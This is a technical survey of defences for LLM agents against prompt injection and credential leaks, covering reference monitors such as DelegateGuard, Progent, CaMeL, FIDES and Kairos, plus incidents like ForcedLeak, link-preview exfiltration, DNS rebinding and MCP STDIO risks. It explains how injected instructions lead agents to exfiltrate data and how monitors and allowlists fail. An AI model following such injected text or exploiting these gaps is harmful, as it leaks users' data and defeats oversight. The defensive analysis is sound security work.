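Whether the formatting step needs a capability depends on what the tool has to do. If the harness can simply send the invoice's text, format.example needs no access to the ledger, and sending no token is the narrowest option. A capability is worth using when the tool must fetch files itself, perhaps because there are hundreds of them or because it runs overnight. In that case, an origin check can establish whether format.example is the right place to send a credential, but it can't limit what format.example does with it. The harness still has to apply the check, because if a redirect carries a macaroon to a third host, that host can use it like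 any other bearer token.

A capability suits the last step, entering the invoice in the books, better than an origin check. Adding an entry and replacing the supplier's bank details both use the address ledger.example, so an origin check would allow both. A token that allows only one new entry for this supplier, within the next ten minutes, would block the change to the bank details. The harness should set these restrictions from the owner's request before the model reads the invoice, so that injected text can't influence them. It can't limit the amount in advance because the amount appears only on the invoice.

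If ledger.example accepts only ordinary OAuth tokens, the harness can apply the same limits itself by putting a gate like AgentCap's in front of the broad token. The ledger will still accept any request the token allows, so the limits apply only to requests that pass through the gate. A tool that can read the token from a file, or run commands on the same machine, can bypass them.

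## What narrowing permissions stops and what it lets through

Narrow permissions limit the damage a tricked agent can do, but the agent can still misuse anything its task legitimately needs. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested where this protection ends by attacking DelegateGuard, the system they built for delegated work such as formatting the confidential contract. DelegateGuard is a reference monitor, a check outside the model that every action must pass before the harness carries it out.

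### The grant and the test

DelegateGuard records each agent's permission as a grant with seven parts:

- the holder, which is the one agent that may use the grant
- the purpose, such as `contract.summarize`
- the labels of the data the holder may move, such as `contract.confidential`
- the operations it may perform, such as reading, transforming or transmitting
- the sinks it may send data to
- the delegation depth, which limits further handovers
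- a mark that shows whether someone has revoked the grant

Trusted code called the adapter writes the first grant from a template for the kind of task the user has requested. When an agent proposes an action, the monitor allows it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is the grant's holder.
2. The action's stated purpose is the granted one or a part of it.
3. The grant lists the operation.
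4. The grant lists every label on the data.
5. The grant lists the sink.
6. Nobody has revoked this grant or any grant it came from.

An agent can pass on permission only in equal or narrower form, as with a macaroon. For a parent's grant P and a child's grant C, labels(C) ⊆ labels(P), and the same goes for operations and sinks. The child's purpose must lie within the parent's, and its depth must be smaller, so every chain of delegation ends. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, so a worker still queued when the user cancels the task can't send anything once it starts.

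In the contract example, the user asks one agent, the orchestrator, for a summary, and the orchestrator hands the formatting to a second agent.

| Part of the grant | Orchestrator | Formatting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | `contract.summarize` | `contract.summarize/format` |
| Labels | `contract.confidential` | `contract.confidential` |
| Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit |
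| Sinks | the user, internal | the user |

If the formatting agent obeys the clause hidden in the contract, the monitor refuses because the outside address isn't among the agent's sinks, even though the holder, purpose, operation and label are all valid. The agent can't get around this by creating a helper that may reach the address, because the helper's sinks must be a subset of the agent's. The finished summary still goes to the user.

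### Attacks that step outside the grant

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacked tasks by combining five office workflows (email, scheduling, contract summaries, code review and customer notes) with three hiding places for the attacker's instruction (a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent) and three goals. The attacker wanted the agent to send data outside, create a helper with wider permission, or act after the user had cancelled. Each attacked task had a harmless version, so a monitor that blocked everything would score zero for usefulness.

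Two small open models attempted these 45 tasks. Qwen2.5 7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 and Llama 3.2 3B in 44, and the monitor blocked every one. Any correct implementation would have done so, because each attack required an action the grant didn't allow. The result still shows that the protection held when the models themselves resisted almost none of the attacks.

In a longer test, Qwen agents exchanged messages and could retry once after a refusal. Without DelegateGuard, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data. With DelegateGuard, 9 of 45 leaked, and the agents finished all 45 harmless runs. Those nine leaks were all in the code-review workflow, where every attacked run leaked even with DelegateGuard, which prevented all leaks in the other four workflows.

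### Attacks that stay inside the grant

To find out why, the researchers wrote 26 further attacks of six kinds. Two kinds request permissions that the grant doesn't include. The other four stay within the grant. They manipulate the stated purpose, leave out a data label, pass a secret to another agent through shared memory, or put a secret in a permitted location that outsiders can read. The table compares DelegateGuard with three simpler defences. Its last two columns come from ten separate tests of misuse that doesn't involve a forbidden destination.

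| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Harmless tasks blocked, of 5 | Actions allowed after cancellation, of 5 | Actions allowed with the wrong data, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| List of allowed sinks | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Data labels checked against sinks | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Search for the secret in the output | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better than a plain list of permitted destinations on the number of leaks, but it adds protection in the last two columns. After a cancellation, the list lets the worker carry on because the worker's destination is still permitted, while DelegateGuard stops the worker because its grant has been revoked. The list also lets a worker send data from outside its task to a permitted destination, because the list checks only the destination. DelegateGuard stopped all ten of these actions and the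 list stopped none.

The label check did equally badly, but it was the researchers' simplified stand-in for systems that track data labels. They accept that a fuller version could do better on channels that outsiders can read.

### Why a permitted public channel stays open

DelegateGuard's three leaks again came from code review. The agent's job there is to comment on a security flaw that is still under embargo, and outsiders can read the comments. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the failure is unavoidable for this type of check. Their Proposition 1 states that a check that ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends can't prevent a leak through a sink that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. The proof is short:

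1. Take an agent with permission to post on a public page, and a harmless comment that the check allows.
2. Replace the comment's text with a secret. Keep the agent, purpose, declared labels, operation, sink and chain of grants the same.
3. The check depends only on the things that stayed the same, so it allows the new comment too.
4. Anyone who reads the page now has the secret.

The argument isn't specific to DelegateGuard, so it also applies to macaroons and lists of sites that limit only where an agent may write.

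Giving the secret its own label would make the two comments differ at the second step, but this doesn't help if the agent needs the embargoed details to write its review, because the grant then has to include their label. Labels also have to be reliable. DelegateGuard's design leaves labelling to the software that connects the agent to each data source, but in these attacks the monitor accepted whatever labels the agent declared, so an agent could omit one.

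The researchers repeated the attacks on three more workflows with public sinks, and 36 of 84 leaked. When they treated every legitimate sink as private, no leaks remained.

Checking content closes the public channel but also blocks legitimate work. The output search in the table caught every leak but blocked four of the five harmless tasks, because those tasks were supposed to deliver confidential material to the user or an internal record. In a test of complete workflows, agents finished 20% of their tasks under the output search and all of them under DelegateGuard. Leaks were also easy to detect because the search looked for a marker planted in the secret. A real secret would be harder to detect if an agent reworded or encoded it.

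Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend requiring grants for every action and adding a content check for sinks that outsiders can read. The four blocked tasks used private sinks, so a check limited to public sinks would not have blocked them. A cap on length would also help, since Proposition 1 covers only checks that ignore length, though a short comment can still contain a password.

The invoice errand has such a channel if the ledger also sends payments. The assistant needs permission to fill in a payment's reference line, and the supplier can read that line.

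### When the first grant is too broad

DelegateGuard enforces whatever grant the adapter writes. The researchers left the monitor unchanged and ran the 45 attacks under eleven versions of the first grant. With the narrowest version, no attack succeeded. With one outside address added for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded. The 15 that still failed were the attempts to act after cancellation.

Other mistakes make the agent less useful. Leaving out permission to transmit, for example, blocked all 45 harmless tasks. A developer will soon notice that error, but not an unnecessary sink or a name missing from a list of headers to remove. The researchers advise allowing no outside sinks by default and requiring the user or an organisational rule to confirm each new one.

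### Having a model write the rules

Templates work for five known workflows but not for whatever a user might ask. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules for each request. The rules list the allowed tools and argument values, and ordinary code checks every tool call against them. The model also proposes new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, then checks whether every call the new rules allow was already allowed by the old ones. If so, the update is a narrowing, and the system applies it automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval.

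In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack, and the solver reports an expansion. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rules to allow posts only to that name. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox. If the model is fooled and proposes a rule for sending email, the solver reports another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

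The solver can detect when the rules grant more permission, but it can't judge whether they should. The to-do list and the injected instruction both arrive by email, and both lead to a request for more permission. Shi and colleagues tested the worst case, an approver who accepts every request. With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 39.9% without Progent. The success rate was 2.5% when the initial rules stayed fixed for the whole task, and zero with careful human review. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a person might be able to read them all.

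Later tests by other researchers gave mixed results. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of Progent. Attacks succeeded in 24 of 629 AgentDojo cases, and the agent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks. When *Bounded Agents* used hand-written rules, no attack succeeded. The quality of the rules seems to matter more than the mechanism that enforces them, as with DelegateGuard's first grant.

### Planning before reading

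CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value such as a name or a summary.
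4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags against policies before each tool call.

CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data and don't give their holder permission to do anything.

Suppose the plan is to read a channel's messages, extract Bob's address and send Bob the time of a meeting. An injected message can't add a step, because the plan already exists, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. A policy that requires the recipient to come from a trusted source would stop the meeting time from going to the attacker.

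Separating the two models without tagging data isn't enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a plan in which the quarantined model helps write a reply. Injected text makes that model quote private notes, and the plan sends them. With tags, a monitor can refuse the reply. The plan can still leak information if it branches on tagged data, because the choice of branch can itself reveal something. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to prevent this by also tagging values that depend on that choice.

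CaMeL gives strong protection but completes fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw*'s test, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The test compares CaMeL with the paper's own rival system, so the set-up may not have suited CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 of the failures, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. In 17 others, the policies blocked the plan, and a stronger model would help only if it found a permitted way to do the task.

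### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested three connected CaMeL agents, all using GPT-5.2. One agent read the database, an orchestrator arranged the work, and a notification agent sent messages. The researchers asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

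The first two agents kept to their plans because each treated the database text as data. The orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The notification agent's privileged model read the injected text and wrote a plan that sent the data to both Julie and the attacker.

The paper's remedy is to send instructions and untrusted values separately, so that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the values. On its multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent running CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the new protocol. The difference between the last two is small, but the database attack shows that an attacker who knows about the gap can use it. The protocol also lowered task completion, though only modestly for the strongest models.

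A DelegateGuard grant that listed only Slack messages to Julie would have blocked the email without changing how the agents communicate. It wouldn't have prevented the injected text from altering the message Julie received.

### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model plan as it goes and uses labels to decide what it may still do. Like SPIDES, the browser design, it gives each piece of data two labels, one for trust and one for permitted readers. Its two main policies are that an action with consequences, such as a payment, must not have been influenced by anything untrusted, and that data may go only to people allowed to read it.

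As in SPIDES, the planning model doesn't see untrusted results, but it can pass them to a tool unread. To find out whether a hidden email asks for a meeting, for example, the planning model can ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question. The answer contains at most one bit, too little to carry an instruction, so a policy may let it influence the next step, although the attacker can still choose the answer.

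FIDES doesn't stop secrets from leaking through the agent's choices of which tools to call and in what order. Someone who can observe those choices may infer something about the secret, just as an attacker can learn from which known web page an agent opens. Costa and colleagues write that preventing these leaks would in effect forbid an agent that has read something secret from calling any tool that may write somewhere public.

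The researchers found no real attack that succeeded on AgentDojo with the policies on. Using GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks across the four areas, compared with 70% to 98.8% for an undefended agent. Some of this drop was deliberate, since many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is unfair because real products ask the user before consequential actions. The paper measures how many tasks an agent can finish without asking. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks, FIDES finished 50.1%, and the paper's own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia tells the planning model the policies so that the model can avoid steps that would need approval.

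Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of individual actions. If an email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of ten tool calls. The system then trusts everything in the email, so a user who misses a hidden line approves it too. The measurements assume that people approve and refuse correctly.

*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reduces the drawbacks of strict rules by postponing decisions. The monitor runs outside the agent's virtual machine. When the policy can't settle whether to allow an action, the monitor holds the action back and lets the agent continue on a temporary copy. For example, a web guide might tell a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Such scripts are common, so the monitor postpones the decision. If the script later tries to send out a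 private key, the policy blocks the request, and a second model or a person can discard the script.

On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% and completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as an undefended agent. A version that refused every uncertain action completed only 42.7% and was no more secure. But the second model reads untrusted text, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it.

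### Misuse that follows the rules

Attacks that satisfy every rule can go uncounted in benchmark scores. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls, and the benchmark counted no successful malicious actions in AgentDojo's banking tasks. But it didn't count cases where injected text had diverted payments to other payees the user already knew. In a travel task, one agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, which the policy didn't forbid. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't stop this class of attack, such as when a seller gets an agent to favour one product among several valid ones.

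Tighter rules catch more of these cases but also block more legitimate work. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of payees reduced completed banking tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The list added no protection in that test, since both models, released in 2026, resisted the standard attack in all 20 trials without any defence.

In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted every selected attack from existing benchmarks, but 17.5% of newly written ones succeeded. CaMeL, a strict design, reduced that to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a defence that filters the text the agent reads, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of tasks. PromptArmor is probably the better choice for an agent that summarises news. For an agent that can make payments, a 7.5% attack success rate is too high, and a developer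 could use CaMeL for just the few steps that move money.

The grant to format.example doesn't stop it from returning the invoice with a different bank account, because the grant allows it to return an invoice. The harness can still detect where the account number came from, as it does with an invoice from files.example, and use the number already on record for the supplier. The returned text then doesn't affect where the money goes, but the owner still has to check the amount.

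## Protections that depend on the environment

When Tran-Truong and colleagues attacked DelegateGuard, they assumed that no attacker could get around the monitor. They call this the standard boundary for a reference monitor, because a monitor can enforce rules only on events that pass through it. The other protections for an agent's permissions also rely on assumptions about the network, the software around the model or the user.

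If an assumption behind a protection is false, the protection can fail closed, blocking the action, or fail open, letting it through. People notice when a protection fails closed because their work stops, but one that fails open can go unnoticed until somebody notices that data is missing.

### Requests that the harness never sends

Suppose the owner talks to the bookkeeping assistant through the messaging app Telegram. A hidden line in an invoice gets the model to end its reply with a link to the attacker's server, with the firm's account number in the address. The harness sends the reply to the owner through Telegram but never opens the link, so neither its address check nor its redirect rules run. But Telegram, like Slack, fetches linked pages to show previews of them. The account number ends up in the attacker's server log without the owner clicking anything.

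PromptArmor, a security company, describes this attack in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*. It found that OpenClaw was exposed by default when used through Telegram. It also set up a test site where developers can check whether their combination of agent and chat app fetches previews, and what data arrives with the request.

A grant like DelegateGuard's wouldn't stop the leak, because the reply goes to the user, who is a permitted sink. The preview lets an outsider read that private sink. Proposition 1 then applies, so no check that ignores the reply's content can prevent the leak.

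Network limits cover some of what the harness misses. In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft posted to the IETF, Syed (2026) recommends that the operating system or container restrict outgoing traffic regardless of the application's own checks. These limits apply to every program on the machine, including a tool's client library that the developer forgot to route through the harness's shared function. They could have stopped the leak from OpenClaw's media download code if the second host was not on the approved list.

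A network limit on the agent's machine doesn't stop link previews, though, because the request comes from the chat company's software and appears in logs under names such as Slackbot. To block these requests, the developer has to switch previews off or apply the address check to every link in an outgoing message. OpenClaw has a setting that turns previews off for Telegram. PromptArmor would like chat apps to offer a preview setting for individual channels.

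### Names that change machines

The harness also has to refuse addresses inside the firm's own network, and a host name alone doesn't show where a request will go. The domain name system (DNS) translates a host name into an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network. Whoever controls a domain chooses the answer and can change it between one lookup and the next. An attack called DNS rebinding takes advantage of this:

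1. The harness looks up files.example to check it. The attacker, who controls the domain, answers with the public address 203.0.113.10, and the check passes.
2. The web client looks up the name again to make the connection. This time the answer is 192.168.1.20, the accounting server in the firm's office.
3. The client connects to the accounting server, and the harness passes the reply to the model.

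Comparing origins doesn't help, because the origin stays the same. The attack works because of the gap between the check and the connection.

On a rented cloud machine, an attacker may try to reach 169.254.169.254, where the large providers run a service that can hand out the machine's credentials. Blocking that number in the text of an address isn't enough because, as Syed points out, an attacker can also reach it through rebinding or through a permitted address that redirects there. The Model Context Protocol's guidance advises against home-made checks on IP addresses because attackers can write the same address in octal, hexadecimal or other forms that such code often misses.

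The remedy is to connect to the same IP address that the harness checked, which programmers call pinning:

1. Look up the name once.
2. Refuse the request if any of the answers is a private address, the machine's own address, or in the special range that includes 169.254.169.254.
3. Connect to one of the checked addresses without another lookup. Keep the original host name for the https certificate check.
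4. Repeat all of this for every redirect.

Requiring https also helps, since the office accounting server won't normally have a valid certificate for files.example.

Developers have left the gap open even in minor functions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026) describes a faulty helper in langchain-openai, a package for connecting LangChain applications to OpenAI's models. The helper fetched images to estimate their token use, and looked up the host name once for the check and again for the download. The harm was limited because the helper passed whatever it fetched directly to an image-processing library.

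OpenClaw already pinned addresses, but its pinning depended on the machine's settings. Many company networks send web traffic through an intermediate server, called a proxy, and set an environment variable that directs programs to it. According to OSV, OpenClaw could then send a request through the proxy without using the pinned address, so the request could go to a different destination from the one OpenClaw had checked. A user who had never heard of the variable could lose the protection by starting OpenClaw on an office computer. Version 2026.3.2 fixed the flaw.

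OpenClaw's browser tool had a similar problem, because Chromium could connect to a different address from the one OpenClaw had checked. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, version 2026.4.10 fixed this by making the tool refuse, under a restrictive policy, any host name that is not on the user's approved list. The protection now fails closed, but it also blocks many harmless sites.

Model Context Protocol's guidance suggests sending a server's outgoing requests through a proxy, such as the open-source program Smokescreen, that blocks internal destinations. The proxy then both looks up each destination's address and checks it. OpenClaw's flaw shows that the proxy must do both, since an ordinary proxy looks up the address without checking it.

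Rebinding also works in the opposite direction, from a website to a tool on the user's computer. A page loads from the attacker's domain, and the attacker then points that domain at the user's own machine. The browser treats both as one origin, so the page's script can send requests to a tool server running there. These requests still carry the attacker's host name, and the MCP Python SDK has a protection that checks for this. According to the security company Mondoo, the SDK did not turn that protection on by default for servers that used HTTP, so an attacker could call the tools of a local server that required no login.

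### A trusted domain with a new owner

A list of trusted sites depends on each domain still belonging to the party the developer meant to trust. Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. In July 2025, the security firm Noma reported a flaw in it called ForcedLeak, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The attacker wrote instructions in the description field of a web form for sales enquiries, which anyone could fill in (The Hacker News, 2025). When an employee later asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent collected sales contacts' details and put them into the address of an image in its answer.

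Salesforce's pages had a protection against this, a Content Security Policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images and other material. But Willison (2025) explains in *ForcedLeak* that the list still included every host under my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain, which was on sale for as little as $5, and the contacts' details appeared in their server's log.

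The browser applied the list correctly, but the protection still let the request through. Checking each redirect would not have helped, because the image address was on the listed domain itself. OpenAI's public-address rule would probably have caught the request, since no crawler would have recorded an address containing those contacts' details.

Salesforce recovered the domain and, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, stopped agents from sending output to untrusted domains. This new protection, Trusted URLs, is also a list. Salesforce later set a stricter default for another product, Agentforce Coworker. According to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the assistant removes web addresses from its output unless an administrator has listed the site. It therefore removes addresses for any site the administrator forgot to list,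 but still allows those for a listed site that has changed hands. PromptArmor advises administrators to avoid broad patterns that cover sites where strangers can post. An end date on each entry would also help, because someone would have to confirm that the firm still uses the domain.

Origins depend on the same assumption. If the supplier went out of business and an attacker bought supplier.example, the harness would send the X-Api-Key to the new owner without detecting a change. The new owner could also get a valid https certificate. The supplier's key might be worthless by then, but a token for a tool server that is still connected to other services might still be useful.

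### Tools that run on the user's own machine

The formatting tool at format.example runs on somebody else's computer, but many other MCP tools run on the user's own. The agent's software reads a command from a configuration file, runs it to start the tool, and exchanges messages with the tool through a direct connection called STDIO (standard input and output). Unless the developer restricts it, the tool has the same access to the machine as the user. It can read the firm's files and any tokens the harness has saved to disk, and use those tokens as the harness would.

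MCP's security policy does not guarantee protection from malicious local servers. According to Model Context Protocol's summary of the policy, such a server can already run any code because the client has started it, and the STDIO connection "is not a sandbox". The official SDKs run whatever command the configuration contains. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after running the command. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* criticised this design as a systemic vulnerability.

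This is most dangerous where outsiders can change the configuration. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives the example of LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, which let people change its configuration without logging in. The researchers found more than 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet. They also ran commands on six live platforms and got their own test entry into 9 of 11 MCP server directories.

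OX's headline figures are less informative. The 150 million downloads measure how widely developers use the software, and the 200,000 vulnerable instances are an upper limit because an attacker still needs a way to change a configuration or persuade somebody to install a tool.

Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change the design. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the company replied that the issue was not a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and to make developers responsible for securing their own code. OX objected that tens of thousands of developers can't be expected to discover the danger on their own.

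Anthropic is right that the SDK can't make a malicious program safe to start, since the program's contents matter as much as the command that starts it. But user permission is a weaker safeguard than Anthropic suggests in its reply. Injected text could make Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, change its own configuration without showing the user the change, and the new command then ran immediately. OX listed four other coding products as vulnerable, including Claude Code, but found that only Windsurf's flaw needed no action from the user.

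OX had suggested that Anthropic limit the SDK to a fixed list of commands or require developers to turn on an option marked unsafe. A list alone would be easy to get around. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already had one, and the researchers bypassed it by using an option of a permitted program to run a forbidden command. The option marked unsafe would at least warn a developer who was about to pass a user's input to the SDK.

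Model Context Protocol's guidance requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command in full and get approval before running it. It also recommends running the program in a sandbox, an environment with access to only the files and connections the program needs. If the owner installs a malicious formatting tool in a sandbox that contains one folder of invoices, the tool can read those invoices but not the payroll or the ledger token. Without the sandbox, wrongly trusting the tool could expose those too.

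### Secrets that the agent never holds

A sandbox doesn't protect a secret that is inside it. The agent can also give one away by mistake, and in PromptArmor's demonstration of link previews, the test site's log included an API key. A credential broker keeps the real credentials outside the agent's environment and attaches them to requests on the way out. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain among the companies that use this method. In the invoice errand, it could work as follows:

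1. The harness runs in a sandbox and sends a request to ledger.example with a placeholder where the token belongs.
2. The broker, outside the sandbox, compares the request with its list of services.
3. If the request matches, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
4. The ledger's reply comes back to the harness, which has never held the token.

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, uses "proxy-managed" as the placeholder for credentials in its sandboxes. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, built its broker on the principle that the sandbox will eventually fail, so the credential should never be inside it. The alternative is to give the agent a real token that expires soon. agentgateway (2026), a project that makes a proxy for agent traffic, objects that this only shortens how long a thief can use the token.

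With a broker, a client that forwards its headers to files.example reveals only the placeholder. But injected text can still make the agent attempt a call it shouldn't, as DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* acknowledges. If the model sends the ledger a request to replace a supplier's bank details, the broker attaches a valid token to that request too. The broker then becomes a confused deputy unless it also limits the actions and values allowed in each request, as AgentCap's gate does.

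A broker can undo the redirect rule if it adds credentials to every request for a listed service, whether or not the request contains a placeholder. For example, if files.example redirects the harness to ledger.example, the harness correctly sends no credential, but the broker then adds the ledger token. Requiring a placeholder prevents this, provided the harness drops the placeholder on a redirect as it would drop a real token.

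The broker also protects only the secrets it holds. The agent can still read a key that a programmer left in a project file, and it can get the credentials at 169.254.169.254 if the sandbox can connect to that address. In those cases the protection fails open. If the broker stops working, the protection fails closed, because the ledger receives a placeholder or nothing.

### Approvals that people don't read

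SOPGuard, SPIDES and OpenAI's rule for links all leave the hardest cases to the user. Tests of these designs either assumed that users answer correctly or didn't examine how they answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them, so their answers may be unreliable.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests they see in Claude Code. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

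Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose than real users because they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why an automatic check would replace most approvals. Even so, a safeguard that misses more than four in five dangerous commands under these conditions is a poor last line of defence.

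The drop in refusals over a session matters for designs that ask for permission often. At SPIDES's average rate, 30 completed tasks would produce about 55 requests. If browser users behave like Anthropic's testers, then late in such a day they would refuse about one dangerous request in twenty.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another method, not because it is unsafe, but the difference suggests that people consider one meaningful question more carefully than a series of small ones.

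The automatic check, a classifier that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It did not get worse in longer sessions. In a separate test with attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The classifier therefore reduces bad actions but does not stop all of them, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

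It makes sense to have ordinary code handle the bookkeeping assistant's routine checks. The harness can compare the bank account on each invoice with the one on record. If they match and the other checks pass, it can save the entry without asking the owner. If they differ, it can show the owner both numbers and the host that supplied the new one. The owner then gets a few requests, each with something specific to judge, instead of one for every invoice. If the owner approves without reading, a wrong account number can still get through. If nobody answers, the harness should treat that as a refusal.

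### The assumption behind each protection

Tran-Truong and colleagues list the duties of the trusted code that writes DelegateGuard's first grant, along with how each duty can fail. The table lists the main protections an agent's developer can combine and how each can fail.

| Protection | Assumption | Effect if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping credentials when a redirect changes the origin | Every request passes through the code that applies the rule | Fails open: another host receives the credential |
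| Comparing origins | One party controls the whole origin and still owns the domain | Fails open: a stranger gets the owner's access |
| List of trusted sites | Listed sites keep their owners and don't forward visitors elsewhere | Fails open: data reaches an unlisted party |
| Opening only public addresses without asking | The choice of address reveals little, and the crawler has recorded no private links | Fails open: data leaks a little at a time, or a private link opens |
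| Refusing internal addresses | The name still points to the machine that the harness checked | Fails open without pinning; with pinning, the request goes only to the checked machine |
| Labelling text by its origin | The labels are correct, and the origin shows who wrote the text | Fails open if a label is too trusting; asks needlessly if it is too strict |
| Token limited to one audience | The receiving server checks the audience | Fails open if it skips the check; fails closed if the two sides write the address differently |
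| Tying a client secret to its issuer | The harness learned the issuer from a source other than the tool server | Fails open: the secret goes to the attacker |
| Capability that holders can only narrow | The agent has no broader credential, and the service understands the restrictions | Fails open if a broader credential is available; fails closed if the service doesn't recognise a restriction |
| Reference monitor with grants | Every action passes through it, and the first grant is narrow enough | Fails open if an action bypasses it or the grant is too broad; fails closed if the grant omits something the task needs |
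| Running a local tool in a sandbox | The sandbox contains nothing the tool shouldn't have and keeps the tool inside | Fails open: the tool can use whatever it reaches |
| Credential broker | The agent can't reach another copy of the secret, and the owner wants the requests it makes | Fails open in both cases; fails closed if the broker is unavailable |
| User approval | The user reads the request and understands it | Fails open if the user approves from habit; fails closed if the harness treats no answer as a refusal |
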